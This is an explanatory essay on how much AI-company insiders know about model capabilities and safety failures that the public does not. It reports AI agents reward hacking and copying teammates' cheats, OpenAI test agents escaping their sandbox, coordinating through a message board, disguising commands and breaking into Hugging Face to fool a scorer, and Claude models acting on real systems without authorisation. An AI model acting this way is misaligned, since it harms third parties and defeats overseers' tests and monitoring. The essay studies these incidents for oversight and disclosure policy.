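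Mythos Preview suggests a fourth exception. Its abilities improved faster than Anthropic had expected from its earlier models, and the company concluded that AI-accelerated research was not the cause. The people behind the advance confirmed in interviews with the company that they had made it without significant help from AI. According to passages of the system card collected in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, Anthropic called this its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive. So the best evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up AI research, an important safety question, was a training secret. Even here, outsiders mostly need to know whether people or AI made the advance. An employee could tell them that without explaining how the method works, which is the part a trade-secret exception protects.

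### Lead times on actual models

The longest known lead times come from older models. According to Buck and Anders, OpenAI finished the main stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before its release in March 2023. This fits miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which reports from OpenAI's own account that the company began recruiting outside experts to probe the model in August 2022. OpenAI kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length, secret for about ten months. The company was well ahead of its rivals at the time, and Buck doubts that it could hold back a leading model for seven months today.

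Companies rarely say when staff first had a newer model, but insiders must have had it by the day outside testers received a copy, so the time from that day to public release is a minimum for their lead. miclchen compiled these dates with the help of an AI model and checked some of them by hand. The dates give a lead of at least 28 days for OpenAI's GPT-5 and at least 12 days for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The real leads may be much longer.

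Sometimes the public learns of a result long before it can use the model. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, noted that OpenAI had a model with gold-medal performance in the most prestigious mathematics competition and would not release it for months. Because the result was public, employees had months of extra access to the model but much less extra knowledge.

The length of insiders' lead over the public on Mythos Preview depends on what counts as the public knowing. On 26 March, 30 days after staff began using the model, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that a data leak had revealed its existence, and Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a model more capable than any it had released. The test results came out 42 days after internal use began, a gap that Buck and Anders describe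 as one month. Customers in general waited 105 days for a model of the same class.

By August, two companies were holding back stronger models. Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2 and said it had no current plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. The public learned of this concern 20 days before the system card was published.

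| Model | Staff had it by | What the public got | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (history) | about August 2022 | release, March 2023 | about 7 months | Buck and Anders |
| o1 (history) | November 2023 | release, September 2024 | about 10 months | Buck and Anders |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | release, 7 August 2025 | at least 28 days | miclchen |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | no published date | result, by August 2025; model "months" later | unknown for the result, months for the model | AI Frontiers |
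| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | release, 5 February 2026 | at least 12 days | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | leak, 26 March; test results, 7 April | 30 days; 42 days | Nolan; Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 April 2026 | release, 23 April 2026 | at least 21 days | miclchen |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | no published date | existence, 14 August 2026; no plan to release the model | unknown for its existence, no end for the model | Axios |
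| GPT-6 Astra | no published date | hacking worry, by 14 August 2026; system card, 3 September | unknown | Axios |

By recent standards, the evaluator's 92-day lead is therefore long for a test result but not for access to a model. Some days of a lead are also more useful than others. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff credited it with several major contributions to research, but the claims did not hold up when colleagues examined them closely. A warning rushed out then on the basis of those claims would have been wrong.

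### How soon an ability spreads

Outsiders first gain an ability when a company releases a model that has it, and later gain it with fewer restrictions through open-weight models. A company that sells access to a model can monitor customers, block some requests and withdraw the model. It loses this control over the ability once someone publishes an open-weight model that also has it, because users can remove the safeguards and keep their copies permanently. The open-weight lag, which is the time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, is roughly how long the public has between a dangerous ability going on sale and becoming available to anyone.

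Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models lagged the leading closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The test was lenient, because an open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resampled sets of benchmark scores. When the researchers required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

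Results are similar for hacking, which is closer to the evaluator's problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight models on short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four months on the short tasks and nearly seven on the simulated attacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI treats the lag as time for people who defend computer systems to use the best closed models to find weaknesses first. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking lag at six to seven months, using a different measure.

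More recent figures vary with the model and the test. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind on its release in December. The lag looks longer on tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. Some open-weight developers probably tune their models to the public tests.

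If the evaluator's company releases its model on 1 June and the lag is four to seven months, a freely available equivalent would appear between 1 October and 1 January, seven to ten months after her test. So a warning given too late for the release could still help a hospital network prepare for the equivalent.

These estimates count from the day a closed model became public, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as both Epoch and Raschka point out. Insiders may therefore have a longer total lead over open-weight users than the published lags suggest. But open-weight developers can improve their models without waiting for anyone else's release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had beaten Claude Fable 5 on a test of finding known software flaws, 66 days after Fable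 5 came out. In the same period, some American companies were slowing their releases over security risks.

### Whether the gap is widening

An August 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers argued that the gap between internal and public abilities could widen. The drop from seven months for GPT-4 to six weeks for Mythos Preview's test results might suggest instead that insiders are losing their advantage. According to the commentary, once a model can do the work of software engineers and researchers, its maker can use it to build the next model faster, and selling it would give competitors the same tool. This reason for keeping a model grows stronger as the model gets better at research, so companies might never release some important systems. Google, for example, already had an internal coding assistant trained on its own data.

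Buck also expects the gap to widen eventually, though he thinks it will shrink first. For now, competition forces companies to release models quickly. A company confident of a solid lead would feel less of this pressure, and the public could then fall far behind what its staff were using. He adds that companies increasingly sell finished applications, from which outsiders learn less about the underlying model.

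AI researchers lean the same way. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only 20% expected companies to release them publicly. One interviewee thought that a company would hold back its full model and sell cheaper ones distilled from it. Others pointed to pressures against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about results. Twenty people is a small sample, and their answers were forecasts.

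The events of 2026 support the prediction only in part. Companies did hold back their strongest models, but they said they held back Mythos Preview and Astra because the models were too good at hacking. That motive differs from the one in the commentary and could fade as safeguards improve. Model 2 is closer to what AI Frontiers predicted, because Anthropic's staff use it heavily for coding and generating data while customers can't buy it. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release them. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), describes another internal model from Anthropic's report, Model 1, which is roughly as capable as Mythos Preview and not meant for wide use even inside the company.

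Model 2 is also only somewhat stronger than Claude Mythos 5, a smaller improvement than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that AI makes its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Companies have also kept releasing models. By Raschka's dates, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 18 days after disclosing Model 2. The gap in access has widened since early 2025, but there is little sign so far that any company is far enough ahead to stop selling its best work.

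The public's knowledge of hidden models has suffered less, though it is limited. Anthropic publishes its risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A model staff began using just after one report could go unmentioned for half a year, unless the company judged it dangerous enough to trigger the 30-day rule in its policy. Staff don't fully understand such a model either. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

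The same lead time would matter more if research sped up. If AI doubled the pace of progress, a 2.5-month lead would contain five months of progress at the old pace, while a regulator or a software company would need as much time to react as before.

### How much of the lead is usable

A warning does no good on the day someone gives it. Outsiders have to check it, and then they have to do something. The evaluator can estimate how long she may safely wait with a simple sum:

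usable time = lead time − time to be believed − time to respond

If outsiders need 30 days to accept that her result is real and 45 more to act on it, she has 92 − 30 − 45 = 17 days to spare. For the response to be finished before the release on 1 June, she has to warn them by 18 March.

| Lead time | Left after 30 days to be believed | Left after 45 more days to respond |
|---|---|---|
| 92 days (the evaluator) | 62 | 17 |
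| 76 days (the 2.5-month estimate) | 46 | 1 |
| 42 days (Mythos Preview's test results) | 12 | none, 33 days short |
| 30 days | 0 | none, 45 days short |

The 30 and 45 days are assumptions, but plausible ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which miclchen quotes, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. That is four weeks, about as long as a sceptical regulator would need to repeat her test. The response could take longer than 45 days. Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos Preview for defending software 63 days before it released a similar model to everyone. If defenders in the evaluator's case needed 63 days instead of 45, her 17 days would become minus one.

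Publishing a software fix can also help attackers. They can start work as soon as they see it, while defenders still have to get it onto people's computers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

She has so little spare time that the order in which she does things matters. Waiting 60 days for the board, for example, would leave outsiders far less than the 75 days they need. The company could also bring the release forward to 15 May, which would leave her no spare time, and she might hear of the change only after the decision.

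A negative result means the response will finish after the release. A warning can still be useful, because people may still be in danger then. A response that finishes 33 days after the release may be months ahead of the first open-weight equivalent.

The calculation fails when harm can occur before release, because it measures the time until the public learns of the ability, not the time until somebody gets hurt. Theft or internal use could cause harm as early as March. If the danger were the same on each of the 92 days, a response that took 75 days would come after 82% of the danger before release had passed. The remaining 17 days would not be spare, because each day's delay would leave people exposed for one more day. But the company can respond to this kind of danger much faster than outsiders can. Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview, for example, was a precaution against damage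 to its own systems. Colleagues who already trust the evaluator's test also don't need 30 days to believe it.

When a company plans no release, the lead time has no end, so the calculation wrongly suggests that the insider can wait indefinitely, even though the model may be in heavy use every day. Charnock and colleagues warn that it may be especially hard to assess what the most advanced unreleased models can do, and so how much harm a thief could cause with one. According to AI Frontiers, a rival country that wants to reach the leading edge would need to steal internal models, since waiting for public ones would leave it months behind. Google had said that its Gemini 2.5 met the second of five security levels, the fifth of which is meant to stop the world's most capable attackers.

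An unreleased model can affect people outside the company even if nobody steals it. Kwon and Casper describe internal use as upstream of release, because companies use these models to decide what to build next and how fast. If the evaluator's company cancelled the June release and kept the model for its own engineers, her lead time would become indefinite. She would do better to count the days until a rival or an open-weight developer reaches the same ability, though that would still leave out theft, and a thief could take the model in March.

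## Checking what outsiders can already learn about safety failures

A long lead time matters little if outsiders can find out the same thing themselves. The argument for a duty to warn applies only to privileged knowledge, and companies, academics and government testers now publish a great deal about how AI models misbehave.

### What anyone can read or test

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the public version of a periodic assessment that the company's policy requires. In it, Anthropic argues claim by claim that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden goals that show up everywhere, then lists ways the argument could fail. For example, the models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, or might recognize tests more often. Anthropic also describes how it monitors the use of its models inside the company and where that monitoring falls short.

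A cybersecurity blogger who read all 186 pages of the company's report wrote in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that two of the four risk ratings had got worse since the previous report, though neither rose above "low". One of these ratings, for known chemical and biological weapons, changed because Anthropic had found an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, so insiders probably did not know about it for most of that time.

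Outsiders can also read what companies promise to do about dangerous models, but they often cannot tell whether a company has kept its promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria borrowed partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Many policies use phrases such as "may consider" for big decisions like pausing development, so outsiders have no clear commitment to check the company against. The scores cover only what companies had written down by 2025, and a company may do more than it writes.

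Independent researchers can test any model that is on sale, so they don't have to rely on what companies write. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) of Harvard Business School ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to find out whether cheating spreads from one AI agent to another. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

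Agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and worked alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting a cheat did not always deter other agents. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

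The study is limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem of the same kind. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. But Vaid needed no inside access, since every model was already available. GPT-4.1, whose cheating rose from 9% to 86% after it saw a single accepted cheat, had been on sale since April 2025, so an outsider could have discovered the effect more than a year earlier.

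Companies publish such findings too. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a DeepMind study in which agents had to write computer-checked mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could redefine a theorem's symbols so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for useful techniques found the fraudulent ones. The agents soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

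Published research already shows that AI agents cheat, that they copy one another's cheating, and that a grader can be fooled, so nobody needs an insider to reveal this. But released models differ so much that their behaviour gives outsiders only weak evidence about an unreleased one. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat, while most of the other models usually copied the cheat.

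### What Anthropic's reviewers saw

In October 2026 three staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They could compare internal and public evidence, which is rarely possible, because they had read the company's internal version of the August report, including examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Those examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

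Their best guess still matched Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have rated the risk correctly but trusted the monitoring too much, and that misplaced trust will matter more as the models become more capable.

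The review was fairly light, and its evidence came entirely from a document that Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR says that the company's feedback changed none of the conclusions. For a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic also shared extensive data that it had not made public. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

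In both cases outsiders learned which way the secret evidence pointed without seeing it. An Anthropic employee who knew of the withheld examples in August had inside knowledge about the monitoring. By late October much of what made that knowledge valuable was public, although the examples were not.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It kept the agents in sandboxes, computers closed off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards so the results would reflect their full abilities. The agents could still use a shared server called Artifactory to install software. OpenAI explains in its technical report that the agents worked out how to leave notes for one another on that server, then used previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet.

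On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on this improvised message board. The next day another agent uploaded a dataset built to make Hugging Face's servers expose private files, including passwords for the company's own systems. Agents eventually ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one machine to having administrator control over several clusters of servers in under 13 hours.

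Some of the ExploitGym problems were unintentionally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, the agents found a way within hours to produce correct answers without solving the problems. But they believed an automated scorer would check how they had got each answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never built that check.

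People inside and outside OpenAI learned about all this in pieces:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| about 26 May | One team had seen an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission | Nothing |
| 27 June | On-call staff had traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, and advised that it need not stop | Nothing |
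| 5 July | Staff had found that someone or something had taken administrator control of Artifactory | Nothing |
| 16 July | Nobody had yet connected the company with Hugging Face's troubles | Hugging Face had suffered a security breach |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI's own agents were responsible | The same, from 21 July |
| 5 August | Much of the story, with an investigation still under way | The agents had worked together through a message board, and the trouble went back to May |
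| 26 August | The findings of a 37-page internal investigation | About 1,200 agents had used the board and 700 had joined the attack |

The public knew about the Hugging Face break-in four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had exposed OpenAI's data. Apparently no employee knew of OpenAI's role during those four days, so none could have warned the public about it.

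The earlier rows are more troubling. By 27 June the on-call staff knew that agents in a hacking test were using the server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. OpenAI took the compromised server offline on 5 July and told its developer, JFrog, about the flaw the next day. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again through a different flaw. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet appreciate the message board or what the agents' communication meant. It concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

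The people who most needed the on-call staff's knowledge in June were therefore their own leaders. Some employees can know things that others in their company don't, just as a company can know things that the public doesn't. The team that saw an agent reach the internet in May could not have predicted an attack on Hugging Face, but its members did know that the sandbox leaked. That fact would have helped the people running the tests far more than it would have helped newspaper readers.

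For five weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the public had the main fact right but several important details wrong. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that Hugging Face had published a 23-page account of the attack, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its earlier post. The Decoder wrote that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test, a claim METR's findings later contradicted. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that people had earlier thought one or two agents were involved. Someone at OpenAI who had read the agents' messages in late July could have corrected both mistakes. The number matters because hundreds of agents recruiting one another is a different problem from one agent going astray. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes one agent's reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should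 continue." Vaid's experiments later produced something similar with commercially available models.

Even the August findings have gaps. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, mostly covering 7 to 13 July. Because there was so much material, they had to hand much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised a command it ran. Their remit excluded the agents' behaviour during training in May and OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the public's knowledge of the early warnings rests on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR says the report notes any important removals. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Forlini noted that OpenAI had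 still not published the prompt its researchers gave the agents.

Outsiders cannot rerun the attack to fill these gaps. The main model was an internal research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used, and OpenAI stopped running it on 25 July, four days before METR's team arrived. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, was also involved, but with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use.

### Incidents nobody had noticed

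Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems three times. All three cases happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

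The search missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August in a batch of transcripts it had overlooked, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as bad. The record of the January incident had been in its files for about seven months, and there is no sign that anyone had read it. An employee can't be obliged to pass on what nobody has noticed. At most, the company had a duty to look, much as the therapists in the Tarasoff case could be liable for a danger they should have recognised.

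Outsiders at the UK's AI Security Institute found another case. They gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, as was then its practice, and ran the model without its usual hacking safeguards. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute reported this on 4 August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October. The outsiders knew first in this case, but ordinary customers could not have repeated the test because they don't get the model without safeguards.

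In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two failings in its models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It rightly pointed out that its system cards had already described both failings. But a reader of those cards would not have known that a model had already broken into somebody's computer, and its owner would have wanted to know.

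### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board to review powerful new models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. The public learned of it in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo told the *New York Times*. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that they had.

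About a year and a half passed between the test and the report. GPT-4 had gone on sale in March 2023, so by the time of the report, anything a tester in India knew about its abilities had been public for over a year. But people using Bing in India could not tell from its answers whether a board had approved the test, and the release of GPT-4 did not reveal that the approval was missing. Information about a model tends to become public when the model is released, but information about a company's conduct may stay secret until someone discloses it.

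Of these failures, this one most clearly needed an insider. Hugging Face disclosed its own breach, the AI Security Institute published its own test, and Anthropic searched its own files.

### Proposals for telling outsiders more

In April 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed a list of facts that AI companies should disclose about models used internally. Existing rules, including California's SB 53, cover internal use in general terms without specifying what information companies should reveal. The missing facts fall under four headings:

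- **Capabilities:** how an internal model is related to the public ones, how far ahead it is in areas such as hacking, how it scores on a few tests relevant to automating AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing goes to such models.
- **Usage:** what work the model does, whether it runs for seconds or for days without a person steering it, and what proportion of changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews.
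- **Safety mitigations:** what protections surround the model, how the company has tried to defeat them, and how the model does on tests of misalignment.
- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, which behaviours it monitors for, and what it plans to do on finding them.

They want companies to give the public general summaries of this information, and to give regulators and trusted auditors the sensitive details through confidential reports or under non-disclosure agreements. For example, a company could tell auditors immediately which family a model belongs to, and tell the public after a short delay. They argue that details of how a company works could help its competitors, and that details of its safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model get around them. They concede that a summary can't protect a company from embarrassment if regulators find something they dislike.

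The proposal would answer some of the questions METR's reviewers raised, since companies would be expected to show whether a model can fool its monitors. It would have done less about the Hugging Face break-in, because its list covers how a company reports and responds to incidents but not the incidents themselves. METR, by contrast, wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder. Such a log might have included what an OpenAI team saw in May, but it would not have included Anthropic's January incident, because nobody had noticed it.

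Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also voluntarily took part in METR's trial assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside the companies, reported in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across the major companies. An employee who wanted to tell the public in August that internal agents sometimes escape their limits would have been repeating what METR had already published.

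Any scheme of periodic reports can leave outsiders waiting for results. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report test scores at each major update of an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. If a company reported only every 90 days, a result from 1 March could go unreported until 30 May.

### Four questions to ask about a fact

These cases suggest a check that an employee can run on anything she knows:

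1. Has anyone published it where the people it concerns could find it?
2. Could a competent outsider infer it correctly from what is public?
3. Could an outsider reproduce it on a released model?
4. Will the company publish it soon enough for people to act?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, her knowledge is not privileged, or won't be for long enough to matter. The second question includes the word "correctly" because of METR's October review, since outsiders who inferred the quality of Anthropic's monitoring from the public report would have overestimated it.

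| Fact | Published? | Can outsiders infer it? | Can they reproduce it? | Published in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents copy a teammate's accepted cheat | Yes | No need | Yes | Already public |
| OpenAI's test agents had reached the internet (known in May) | No | Only that such things happen | No, since the model was internal | No, after the attack |
| Anthropic's withheld monitoring examples | Only METR's conclusion from them | Not correctly | No | The conclusion, after about ten weeks |
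| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval | No | No | No | No, about 18 months later |

The answers for the last three rows describe what outsiders could have learned when the insiders first knew.

The hypothetical evaluator can run the same check on 1 March. Suppose her test counts how many of 50 simulated company networks a model can break into, and her unreleased model breaks into 30, a result nobody has published. An outsider who runs the test on the best released model gets 8. The best score has been doubling every six months, so a competent outsider would expect about 11 by June. Outsiders can therefore work out that the next model will be better at hacking, but only the company's staff know that its score will be nearly three times what outsiders would expect.

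Her company plans to publish the result on 1 June. That is soon enough for a curious reader but too late for people who defend networks, if they need the 45 days assumed earlier to respond. They would have to see the result by 17 April, even if they believed the company immediately. So her result is privileged in March by all four questions, although the privileged part is smaller than the headline score.

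She would have to repeat the check whenever something changed. If a rival released a model on 1 April that broke into 28 of the 50 networks, outsiders could measure almost everything she knew about the danger, and the defenders would have their warning without her. But suppose a colleague on the monitoring team had learned that the company's monitors missed a third of the model's attempts to leave its sandbox. Outsiders would learn nothing about those monitors from the rival's release, or from the company's own release on 1 June unless the system card mentioned them.

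## Weighing what insiders' opinions add to the public evidence

Someone with inside knowledge can also warn people through insider testimony, which means telling them what she believes without sharing the evidence. In the autumn of 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI gave the public such testimony, mixing public facts, inside knowledge and opinion.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

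Coxon, 27, had spent three years helping to train models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September he resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, and self-improving AI does the research to build its own successors. He gave an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) the next day, and NDTV reproduced most of his posts. Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, and Gizmodo's *'The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All'* compared his claims with what people already knew.

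| Coxon's claim | What kind of claim it was | What outsiders already had |
|---|---|---|
| The companies are racing towards AI that improves itself | Public | In May the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%, as Axios reported |
| "Superhuman systems that can hack anything" will come soon | Opinion, resting on public events | Both companies had announced that their models had broken out of test environments, as Huamani recalled |
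| Models know when someone is testing them | Public | Anthropic had discussed the problem in its August risk report |
| No other human activity is as dangerous | Opinion | Gizmodo pointed to a current war involving the country with the largest nuclear arsenal |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Opinion | The summer's incidents |
| Senior people are more afraid in private than in the press | Inside knowledge | Only what those people said publicly |
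| Many at OpenAI have not taken in the stakes, while Anthropic's staff have but feel locked in a race | Inside knowledge, as one man's impression | Complaints from former OpenAI staff, and few about Anthropic |

Coxon reported that executives and senior researchers sound more frightened in private than in public, which only someone who had heard them talk privately could know. He gave no names, so outsiders could not check the report, and one researcher hears only some conversations. His report became more credible when colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that one of them, the safety researcher Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate".

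Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later. So the claim that neither company is acting responsibly is mostly a judgement about joining the race at all, and a careful outsider could have reached it from the news.

### Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks

Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Several better-known people had already given comparable odds. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20% and Elon Musk at up to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance that things go "really,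 really badly", which may cover more than extinction.

Hubinger's number also rested less on secret test results than many readers may have assumed. In a follow-up that NDTV quoted, he called the risk from present models low, and METR's reviewers later agreed about the July models. He was worried about a superintelligence that would arise once AI began improving itself. He said this was happening faster than Anthropic had thought, which the company had already said publicly.

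Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) argued that it seemed reckless not to take these insiders seriously, given that they see models the public has not seen. Their access is a good reason to believe them about what those models can do, but a weaker reason to believe their forecasts about a machine nobody has built.

Hubinger's most informative statement was that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. Outsiders could see that the company had published no convincing plan, but they could not rule out an unpublished one. Hubinger could rule one out, because a serious plan would almost certainly have passed through his team. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* similarly pointed out that the person responsible for the work was describing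 its state.

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He also wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems and could only nudge them towards better behaviour. The second point was already largely public, since Amodei had written that training an AI was "more an art than a science". But outsiders mostly knew the views of famous executives and had little idea what junior staff thought, so they could not have worked out how concern varied with rank.

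Marks gave no figures, and the pattern has more than one possible cause. Buck's guess that technical staff know less than the chief executive implies that senior staff see more of the company's evidence. If people grow more worried as they see more, their concern is evidence of danger. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company that put more weight on safety, and its earliest recruits may have arrived worried and then been promoted, in which case the pattern reflects who joined first. Someone could tell these explanations apart by asking whether individual employees became more concerned after a promotion.

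Marks's claim also seems to conflict with a report from seven months earlier. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* found in February that most people at these companies remained optimistic about steering the technology without damaging society. Opinion may have shifted over the summer. Someone could also be optimistic and still see a 10% chance of disaster.

### David Robinson's essay

Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned after three and a half years, and *The Atlantic* published his essay about the company on 3 October. Since his job was to tell the public about new models, the reports presumably already included much of what he knew about their dangers. The published extracts from the essay deal mainly with how OpenAI works.

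His central argument needed no inside knowledge. He wrote that OpenAI looks for problems after the fact and improves its safeguards in response, which guarantees periodic failures that grow as systems become more capable. He cited the Hugging Face break-in, which was already public. He also called the industry's measures of whether AI shares human values "coarse", which a reader of system cards could have worked out.

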